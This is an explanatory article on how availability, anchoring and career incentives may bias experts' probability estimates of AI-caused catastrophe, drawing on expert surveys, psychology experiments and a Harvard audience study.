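# Cognitive biases in expert estimates of AI risk: availability, anchoring on other experts, and career incentives

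## What would it mean for an expert's estimate of AI risk to be biased?

An AI-risk estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, usually by a given date. Machine-learning researchers, AI company staff, AI safety specialists and practised forecasters have all given estimates, which in some comparisons differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Part of the reason may be psychological. People tend to judge how likely something is by what comes easily to mind, to stay close to numbers they have already seen, and to believe what suits them, including what suits their careers. Experts may do the same when they estimate AI risk, but this is hard to establish because there is no known correct answer to compare their estimates with.

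### The estimates

Much of the evidence on AI researchers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has sent to authors at machine-learning conferences four times since 2016. The newest answers date from December 2024 and were published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, heard back from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 responses. Half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. The median has doubled since 2023, when 1,321 researchers answered one wording of the question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) later compared a Harvard audience with those 2023 figures.

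*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, polled a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts). It asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried participants were all domain experts and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, a split that also appeared in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (the XPT). The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers people who attended a 2026 summit on existential security, 59 of whom let the organisers publish their answers.

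| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors (ESPAI), December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts on the institute's panel, May–June 2026, assuming slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| The same experts, assuming rapid progress | The same | Median 10% |
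| AI-safety leaders at the summit, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Worried experts in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration | The same | 0.12% |

Some individual experts give higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50%, with no time frame. It also lists Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years unless there is regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

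Some of the spread in these estimates arises because the experts were answering different questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The median expert on the institute's panel gave 1% by 2030, even assuming rapid progress. In the 272-expert study, a catastrophe meant a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the panel's threshold was a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The panel was estimating a rarer event, so bias isn't needed to explain its lower number. The disagreement in the adversarial collaboration is harder to explain this way, because both sides were forecasting the same outcome by the same date.

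### Availability, anchoring and motivated reasoning

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, adopt a definition of cognitive biases as cases where the mind reliably forms a picture "systematically distorted compared to some aspect of objective reality". A bias in this sense is a tendency for many people in the same position to err in the same direction, so a single wrong estimate does not qualify.

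Availability is judging how likely something is by how easily examples or scenarios of it come to mind. An expert who has spent a week reading detailed stories about an AI takeover may rate takeover as more likely only because it is easy to picture. Availability can also lower estimates. Roy-Stang and Davies, following a 2008 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, note that people might underrate unprecedented risks, such as human extinction, because they have no examples to remember. They also think companies could have a similar effect by repeating often enough that their products are safe.

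Anchoring occurs when a person's numerical judgement moves towards a number they have already seen. This can happen even when the number carries no information, but experts rarely face that situation. A colleague's estimate of 10% may reflect something the colleague knows, so moving some way towards it can be sensible, and only movement beyond what that information justifies is anchoring. The direction of the bias depends on where the expert started. A widely quoted 10% would raise the estimate of a researcher otherwise inclined to say 0.1% and lower that of one inclined to say 60%, so the two would appear to agree more than their evidence warrants.

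Motivated reasoning is unconsciously weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. An engineer who likes working at an AI company has a reason to find the arguments for danger weak, and a safety researcher whose funding depends on the danger has a reason to find them strong. Someone who knowingly states a number that differs from what he believes is instead engaged in strategic reporting, and his private estimate may be sound. Because motivated reasoning is unconscious, asking people about it reveals little. According to the Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from SMARTmania, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. Her statement does not tell us whether her salary has moved her estimate, and she may be no better able to tell than we are.

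Others have listed biases that might matter for AI risk. Andrew Critch, an AI-safety researcher, drafted a list in 2018 and published it some years later. He warned that many bias experiments had failed when psychologists repeated them, so he included only effects that he thought had held up, such as the illusion of control, insensitivity to the size of a harm, and the habit of continuing with a failing project. Most of the biases on his list would lead AI developers to underrate the danger, and none of them is among the three defined here. Roy-Stang and Davies start from a literature that names more than 200 biases. They pick those they judge relevant, describe how each could affect opinions about AI, and propose experiments to test whether it does. Neither list is evidence that any expert's estimate is distorted, and Critch's warning applies equally to experiments on availability and anchoring.

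### Bias, noise, selection and honest disagreement

Suppose that the evidence available today supports some probability *t*. One expert's estimate *x* can then be written as

*x* = *t* + *b* + *e*

where *b* is a shift that all the experts share and *e* is that expert's own scatter, which averages out to zero across the group. The shared shift is bias. The scatter is noise: the argument someone happened to read last, a bad mood, a careless choice between 5% and 10%.

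Averaging experts' estimates reduces noise but leaves the shared bias, *b*, unchanged. With *n* independent experts, the variance of the average noise is one *n*-th of the variance for a single expert. As a hypothetical example, if the evidence supported 4%, every expert leaned upwards by 6 points, and the scatter had a standard deviation of 15 points, a survey of 1,500 experts would return an average near 10% with a standard error of about 0.4 points. The result would look precise but be 6 points too high. ESPAI's size is its great advantage over a panel of 22, but it does not reduce any bias that most AI researchers share.

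Bias is hard to separate from noise in real forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the total variation in its panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The disagreement might be noise, different biases in different people, or different readings of the evidence, and we cannot tell which from this split.

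A selection effect comes from who joins a group or answers a survey, and it can appear even if no one's beliefs have changed. In the Harvard study, for example, people who came to a public event on AI existential risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in the 2023 ESPAI. The question was slightly different, the answers came in bins, and more than two years had passed, but the obvious cause, also given in the study, is that the attendees chose to come.

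ESPAI may have a milder version of the same problem. A reader commenting under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may never have opened the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15%. That would inflate the estimates. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. The newest round has an even lower response rate, and AI Impacts thinks it under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences where the survey gets its addresses. It is unclear whether this raises or lowers the median. The company researchers who have spoken publicly give high estimates, but Palisade Research, the nonprofit that filmed Phuong, Irving and others, says it found them through its own contacts and that safety team members are over-represented.

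Even when we know which way a survey's sample is skewed, we can misjudge how that affects its risk estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Despite their optimism, these researchers could well give high risk estimates, since the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk by 2100 five times higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow.

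Another kind of selection occurs because a median of stated probabilities leaves out experts who decline to give one. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put it at 60–80% and others said it was low, while a further group answered that nobody knows enough to make an estimate.

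Careful experts can also disagree honestly, because they have different evidence or because they weigh the same evidence differently for reasons they can defend. In written explanations to the institute, its forecasters argued over whether smaller AI disasters would frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Those who think so will give lower estimates than those who don't, and both can cite historical examples. The worried and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration remained far apart after working through the question together, which could be due to stubbornness or to a real difference in how they think the world works.

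### Testing estimates without an outcome

Measuring an error directly requires knowing the right answer. A weather forecaster who says "10%" on many days can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. This match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen at most once and nobody would survive to compare the estimates with the outcome.

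Survival would also be weak evidence about whose estimate was better. Suppose one expert puts the risk by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If humanity is still here in 2100, the first expert gave that outcome a probability of 99% and the second gave it 90%, so the evidence favours the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1. If the second expert had said 50%, the ratio would still be only about 2 to 1. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped develop modern neural networks, seems to accept the difficulty. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he told the BBC "Nobody knows how to estimate it," while calling 10% within a decade a not unreasonable figure.

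Four kinds of test remain, and none of them needs the catastrophe to happen or not happen.

Researchers can change a feature of the question that should make no difference, assign the versions at random, and see whether the answers change. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, so a large gap must come from the question. This is the strongest evidence available that something other than the risk itself affects the estimates, but it doesn't show which estimate is better. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that two ways of asking for the same date gave different dates, and they state that they do not know whether either is more accurate. People can also disagree about which features are irrelevant, since respondents may read two wordings as two different questions.

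A second approach is to check one person's answers against each other. A catastrophe caused by AI cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause, and the institute's experts gave medians consistent with this: assuming rapid progress, 10% for AI and 15% for all causes. A respondent to the 272-expert study who gave 18 separate risks a 10% chance each, and thought them independent, would have to believe there was about an 85% chance that at least one would strike by 2030. The figure could be much lower if the risks tend to strike together, so these answers are not contradictory, but a respondent who had never done the calculation might be surprised by it. An inconsistency proves that at least one answer is wrong, but consistency proves very little, because a person who says 90% for AI and 95% for all causes is as coherent as one who says 0.1% and 0.2%.

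Researchers can also compare groups whose incentives differ, such as company employees, academics and people paid by safety charities. If career incentives influence beliefs, the groups' estimates should differ in the direction that their careers favour. But people also choose jobs partly because of what they already believe about AI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, says he would leave if he did not think his work reduced that risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. The estimates of people who stay and people who leave may therefore differ even if no employer has ever changed anyone's mind. The groups also know different things, which could also explain a gap. Following the same people through a change of job would help, although some may have moved because their view of AI had already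 changed.

Finally, researchers can score the same people on questions that do resolve. The institute's panel also forecast whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave this 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2030. Such questions have definite answers if they are worded precisely. Days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and the institute ruled that this did not count because the models were already out. Scores on a series of such questions would show who is well calibrated about the next few years of AI, which matters because, as Grace and colleagues concede, AI researchers are experts in AI research and not in forecasting. Applying those scores to estimates of extinction by 2100 assumes that skill at forecasting frequent, near-term events extends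 to a distant event with no precedent. Nobody has shown that it does, and a short record is least informative about probabilities as low as these.

### A biased belief can still be true

If one of these tests finds a bias behind an expert's estimate, the estimate may still be correct, because what causes a belief does not determine whether it is true. A man who fears house fires only because he once watched a vivid film about one may still live in a house with bad wiring. Likewise, finding a bias behind a high estimate does not show that the risk is low.

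A bias changes how much an expert's estimate is worth as evidence. Imagine a researcher who would say 10% whatever the facts were, because everyone around her says 10%. She is just as likely to say it if the risk is high as if it is low, so her estimate gives a listener no reason to move toward 10%, whether he started at 1% or 30%. To correct for a bias, he would need to know its size and direction.

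That kind of correction is seldom possible for estimates of AI risk, because each of the three biases can raise or lower an estimate, and several may act on one person at once. Vivid takeover scenarios might push an expert's estimate up while her enjoyment of her job at an AI lab pushes it down, leaving it reasonable by luck. Removing only one of these biases would make her estimate worse.

An expert's bias matters more when she gives only a number than when she gives an argument. Others can examine an argument's premises without asking how she came to hold them, but with a bare number they can examine only the number and whatever produced it.

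## Do vivid or recent examples distort judgements of catastrophic risk?

Experts have no historical frequency for AI destroying a civilisation, so they have to estimate its probability another way. One way is to judge it by how hard the event is to imagine. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argued that people judge many frequencies and probabilities by how easily they can recall or imagine examples. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something is easy to recall for another reason, such as being famous or frightening.

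In their best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether K and four other consonants appear more often as the first or third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people thought that most of them were more common in first place. English text has about twice as many words with K in third place as words that start with K, but the ones that start with K come to mind more easily. In another experiment, people listened to 39 names, for example 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Asked which sex had appeared more often, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly picked the one with the famous names.

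Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how likely a seemingly unique event is by making up scenarios, stories that lead from the present to the event. The event seems likely if they think of a compelling story, and nearly impossible if they can't think of a reasonable one. As an example, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that many readers must have found an accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing a film about one. They also expected people to consider only the simplest stories, and to find it hard to think of a different ending once they had settled on one.

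This part of their theory matters most for AI, but they did not test it. All ten experiments used questions with known answers, and for the nuclear war film they relied on readers' own memories.

### Ease of recall or amount recalled?

The famous-names result has another possible explanation. People recalled more of the famous names, so they may have judged by how many they remembered rather than how easily they remembered them. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990) tried to separate the two with a task in which they would push judgements in opposite directions. Each of four groups, 40 students in total, described either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. All the students then rated their own assertiveness. Describing twelve assertive occasions gives students more evidence that they are assertive, but it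 is also harder than describing six.

The students who described six assertive occasions rated their own assertiveness at 6.3 out of 10 on average, and those who described twelve rated it at 5.2. For unassertive occasions the pattern reversed, with ratings of 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after twelve. The students asked for twelve examples seem to have reasoned that behaviour so hard to recall couldn't be typical of them. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second experiment with 158 students reached it, though the differences were only about half a point on a nine-point scale.

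As Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) point out, people who went by the number of examples would show the opposite pattern, so psychologists took this design as the standard evidence that ease of recall matters. The design has not held up well. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated twelve experiments on a large, nationally representative sample. All but the assertiveness study gave the original result.

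It is therefore unclear how listing twelve ways AI could kill everyone would affect an AI researcher's estimate of the risk. If she judges risk by how many examples she can think of, the exercise should raise her estimate. But if she judges it by how easily they come to mind, struggling after the fifth might lead her to conclude that catastrophe is hard to bring about and lower her estimate.

### Judging causes of death

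Causes of death are closer to AI risk than letters and names are, and people's estimates of how often they kill can be checked against official statistics. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death, and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans and by what factor. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students thought strokes killed more, and on average the students believed accidents killed about 25 times as many. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed 20 times as many.

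When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked another group of participants to estimate the number of deaths directly, people overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also tended to overestimate sensational causes, such as floods, and underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes. Local newspapers reported sensational deaths far more often, so availability seemed a natural explanation.

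In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky used these findings to introduce availability to people who study global catastrophes. He also cited a follow-up study in which the errors correlated at 0.85 and 0.89 with selective reporting in two newspapers.

The second pattern has since become doubtful. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, found that the original researchers had never tested it statistically. He tested it, adding a German and a Swiss study that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage for the same causes. He ranked the causes by true frequency, media coverage and people's estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared 22 dramatic causes with 17 undramatic ones. Relative to their true ranks, dramatic causes ranked about 0.26 higher than undramatic ones in media coverage. In people's estimates the gap was only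 0.03, and the combined data favoured no gap over a gap by about 7 to 1. The American participants of the 1970s exaggerated dramatic risks, but the German and Swiss participants did not.

In all three studies, the number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among those they knew did predict their estimates. This is still a kind of availability, but Pachur concludes that people are more selective about which examples they use than Tversky and Kahneman supposed. They seem to discount examples from the news, perhaps because they know that news coverage is unrepresentative.

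His method tests only whether people rank risks in the right order, so it could miss a tenfold overestimate of a dramatic risk that left the ranking unchanged. This limitation matters for AI because experts disagree mostly about the size of the risk. Even so, the finding weakens the common argument that experts must be overestimating AI risk because films and newspapers are full of it. If experts discount such material, as the German and Swiss participants seem to have done, it may have little effect on their estimates.

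### Do professionals make the same mistakes?

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. Experts might do better on questions in their own field.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978) with a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. It had branches for causes such as the battery and the fuel system, and a last branch for all other problems. Students who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "other". A second group saw the diagram with some of the main branches removed. Their estimate for "other" should have risen to about 47% to include the missing causes, but it was only 14%. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing.

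An AI expert who works from a list of ways AI could cause extinction may make the same mistake and leave too little probability for routes missing from the list, which would make her estimate too low. A list of safeguards could make her estimate too high if she forgets that some protection might come from a source she hasn't thought of.

A study of doctors suggests that recent examples can distort expert judgement. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy among internal medicine residents* (2010), Mamede and colleagues had 36 hospital trainees review written cases and then diagnose new ones. Some of the new cases resembled a disease the trainees had just read about but had a different diagnosis. Second-year trainees scored 1.55 out of 4 on these cases and 2.19 on the others. First-year trainees showed no drop, so an extra year of experience did not protect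 against the error and may have encouraged it.

In *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (2021), Ly analysed records of about 417,000 patient visits for shortness of breath and 7,370 emergency physicians. On average, the physicians tested 9% of these patients for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In the ten days after a physician diagnosed one, that physician's testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points. Ly found no significant change over the following 50 days.

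The effect in Ly's study is real but modest, at about 15% of the usual testing rate. A 15% increase would raise an AI-risk estimate from 10% to 11.5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' and the worried experts' estimates differed by a factor of more than 160, so availability would have to be far stronger among AI experts to explain much of that gap. It might be, because AI experts have no past extinctions to steady their judgement, whereas physicians have thousands of past patients.

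### Never having seen an extinction

Yudkowsky worries that people underrate the risk of extinction because they have no examples of it to remember, and he bases this worry on research about floods. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen, and many refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily. Dams and levees can add to the problem by preventing the small floods that would have kept people careful. People take fewer precautions, and a large flood then does so much damage that average yearly losses go up.

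Judgements of catastrophic risk depend on what people remember as well as on what has happened. Yudkowsky credits Milan Ćirković with pointing out that the eruption of the Toba volcano, about 75,000 years ago, may have left only a few thousand humans alive. Nobody remembers it because it happened long before writing.

Experiments on gambling support the same conclusion. When people learn the odds of a gamble only by playing it repeatedly, they tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. This is partly because they may never see the rare outcome. If it has a 1% chance on each try, someone who tries 50 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing it, and may then treat it as impossible. Everyone alive today is in a similar position with human extinction, except that no one could have seen it and survived to estimate its probability.

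An expert can avoid this error by reasoning about causes instead of relying on memory, and many arguments about AI risk require that kind of reasoning. It is therefore unclear how far the flood-plain research applies to someone who has thought about AI risk for years. It probably applies better to a machine-learning researcher who first sees the question in a survey and has ten seconds to answer it.

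### Stories and incidents

Availability could instead lead AI experts to overestimate the risk, because they have many examples to help them imagine it. Novels and films have depicted machine takeovers for decades, some researchers now write detailed scenarios, and there were well-publicised AI incidents in 2026. Tversky and Kahneman observed that seeing an overturned car temporarily makes an accident seem more likely, and an AI system that gets out of its developers' control could affect an expert in the same way.

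Incidents are harder to interpret than films because they are also evidence. An expert who learns that an AI system has done something she thought unlikely should change her estimate, and the change is a bias only if it is larger than the incident justifies. The flood research suggests that people may also err in the other direction. If they treat the worst event so far as the worst that could happen, they might conclude from a run of contained incidents that AI accidents are always containable.

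The newest ESPAI answers are from December 2024, so the incidents of 2026 cannot have contributed to their median of 10%, though they may affect the next round.

Detailed scenarios can also mislead through the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. This is always an error, because the single event happens every time the combination does. Yudkowsky describes an experiment at a forecasting congress in the early 1980s. One group of professional analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although its question described a narrower event. The invasion supplied a reason for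 the break, which made the story easier to believe.

The usual explanation for this error is that people judge how likely a story is by how well it fits their idea of the world, which is not quite the same as judging by how easily it comes to mind. Someone reading an AI takeover scenario could do both. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture and more convincing, but less likely to come true exactly as written.

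Readers of such scenarios will not necessarily overestimate the total risk, because people also tend to underestimate how likely it is that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, the probability that all seven happen is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, which is lower than most people guess. If each has only a 10% chance, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, which is higher than most people guess. A single takeover story is like the first case, because every step has to go as described. Extinction from AI is more like the second, because any one of several routes would be enough.

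An expert who has one vivid story in mind may therefore give that story too much probability and the other routes to catastrophe too little, so their overall estimate could be too high or too low. Yudkowsky also warns about detailed reassurance. Someone might argue that AI will be safe because regulators will act, companies will cooperate, and the technical problems will be manageable. Each added claim makes the argument sound more solid, but the argument fails if any one of the claims is false and nothing else compensates.

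Listing the routes separately also changes estimates. In the car experiment, splitting one branch of the diagram into two made people assign more failures to it in total. Psychologists call this unpacking. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built it into a model called support theory, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A more detailed description reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, so they tend to give it a higher probability even when it covers the same event. On this theory, asking about extinction from "AI-designed diseases, AI-run weapons, or any other AI-related cause" should produce higher estimates than asking about extinction from AI. Spelling out the ways humanity could survive should produce lower estimates of extinction. The theory does not determine which description gives the better estimate,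 because unpacking may correct an oversight or overcorrect for it.

### An audience before and after a talk

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event for a book arguing that advanced AI will kill everyone. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both drawing out the case for danger and raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also ran the survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, and 89 people answered both before and after the event.

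The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, but 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
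| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Availability and ordinary persuasion would explain this pattern equally well. Spending an hour on extinction makes it easier to imagine, especially for people who had rarely imagined it before. Persuasion would also affect people who had not heard the arguments most, because they had the most to learn. Both explanations fit the small change among people who already knew a great deal. Everyone received the stories and the arguments together, so the survey cannot separate their effects.

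The share of participants who felt very or completely confident also rose, from 17% to 28%. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs. Availability could also explain it, since someone who can picture an event clearly may feel surer about it even if she has learned nothing. Kestin and Soares acknowledge social pressure as another possible explanation. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The study had no comparison audience that heard a different talk or no talk.

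Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who barely knew them. This doesn't fit a simple availability account well, because if years of reading takeover scenarios pushed estimates up, those who knew the arguments well should have started higher. But selection could have hidden a difference. Someone who knows little about AI risk but spends an evening at a talk about extinction is probably more worried than most people who know little about it.

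The survey provides almost no evidence about experts. Only ten respondents described themselves as experts, nobody verified this, and two of the ten changed their answers. Applying the rest of the evidence on availability to AI experts means extrapolating from studies involving letters, causes of death, faulty cars and hospital patients.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could recruit AI experts who had all read the same takeover scenario some time ago and have a random half retell it before giving an estimate. Retelling would bring the scenario back to mind without adding information, so a higher average in that group would be hard to attribute to new arguments. A second experiment could have experts retell a story in which humanity handles AI well, to see whether their estimates fall by as much as any rise in the first.

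## How far do the wording and the numbers in a question move the answer?

An expert's estimate of AI risk depends on how the question is asked as well as on what she remembers or imagines. A number in the question may pull her answer towards it, and the required answer format may favour high or low numbers. In one survey about extinction, changing the question cut the median answer by a factor of several hundred thousand.

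### The wheel of fortune

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65 in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. Although the number was irrelevant to the question, the median answer was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

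Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman later proposed a measure of this pull, the anchoring index, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995):

index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman found an average index of about 0.49 across 15 questions.

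If anchoring worked equally strongly on AI-risk estimates, experts who had just considered a figure of 1% and experts who had just considered 20% would give median estimates about 7 points apart. That is more than the difference between ESPAI's medians of 5% in 2023 and 10% in the newest round. But the two sides in the adversarial collaboration would need anchors about 55 points apart to produce the gap between their estimates of 0.12% and 20%.

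This calculation measures distance in percentage points, but experts may think in ratios, so that going from 0.1% to 1% feels as big a step as going from 1% to 10%. With the same index on a ratio scale, anchors that differ by a factor of 20 would produce estimates that differ by a factor of about 3. For estimates to differ by a factor of 160, the anchors would have to differ by a factor of more than a million. On either scale, anchoring of ordinary strength could explain much of the difference between 5% and 10%, but not much of the difference between 0.12% and 20%.

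Anchoring has survived replication better than many effects in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) put four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four produced large effects, bigger than the original ones. But the anchors also gave people real information. The researchers told one group that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York and the other that it is less than 6,000 miles away. Both statements are true, and someone unsure of the distance might reasonably use them.

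Numbers that people see only in passing seem to affect estimates much less. Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, repeated earlier experiments on irrelevant numbers in the surroundings, such as one in a product's name, and found little sign of an effect. Glancing at a headline about a 10% risk would therefore probably affect an expert's estimate less than being asked in a survey whether the risk is above or below 10%.

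### Does the anchor change the belief or only the number?

Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust in the right direction but stop too soon, perhaps at the first value that seems plausible. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed that people selectively recall facts that fit the anchor. Someone who considers whether the answer could be 65 thinks of reasons why it might be, and still has them in mind when she makes her own estimate. Harris and colleagues (2019) tried several times to reproduce a key result behind this theory and failed.

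Frederick and Mochon (2012), in *A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring*, argued that an anchor can change how people use a scale without changing their beliefs about the world. People who have just estimated the weight of a small animal give a lower number of pounds for a giraffe. This may be because a thousand pounds seems heavier after thinking about a small animal, rather than because they imagine a smaller giraffe.

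If an anchor makes an expert recall evidence selectively, it has changed what she believes, and probably what she would advise a government to do. If it only changes how she uses the probability scale, two experts could be equally worried and still report 1% and 10%. Part of their disagreement would then be about what the numbers mean. Asking which policies they support might reveal this, since experts who agree about the danger should tend to support similar policies, whatever numbers they give.

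### Estate agents and judges

Anchors can sway experts even when they have detailed information about what they are judging. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, tour a house and read a packet of information that differed only in the asking price, which ranged from $65,900 to $83,900. Agents who saw the lowest price valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw the highest valued it at $75,190. The gap between these valuations was about 41% of the gap between the asking prices, compared with about 48% for business students. Few of the agents named the asking price among their main considerations, though the students were more willing to admit using it.

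An asking price carries some information, because the seller may know things that aren't in the packet, but a number that carries none can also move experts' judgments. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them roll a pair of dice, loaded to show a total of 3 or 9. After comparing the sentence with that number of months, those who rolled 3 gave an average sentence of 5.28 months, and those who rolled 9 gave 7.81. The index is again about 0.42.

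This result calls for caution because only 52 people took part in the dice experiment, most of them junior lawyers with little experience of sentencing, and they were deciding a case on paper. But anchoring also affects experienced judges. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) asked US magistrate judges to award damages to a badly injured plaintiff. Some first had to rule on a hopeless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000. They awarded $882,000 on average, while judges who had not seen the motion awarded $1,249,000.

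Bystranowski and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, combined 29 studies and found a clear anchoring effect overall. They also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, so the true effect is probably smaller than the average. They found preliminary evidence that legal expertise affects its size.

Professional status is a rough measure of knowledge, so some psychologists have varied knowledge directly. In *Resisting Anchoring Effects*, Smith and Windschitl (2015) distinguished metric knowledge, which is knowing roughly how large the numbers in a subject tend to be, from mapping knowledge, which is knowing how items rank against each other. Someone with only mapping knowledge might know that Nigeria has more people than Ghana but not whether either population is nearer to 10 million or 200 million. Participants became less prone to anchoring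 after studying material that improved their metric knowledge, but not after improving their mapping knowledge.

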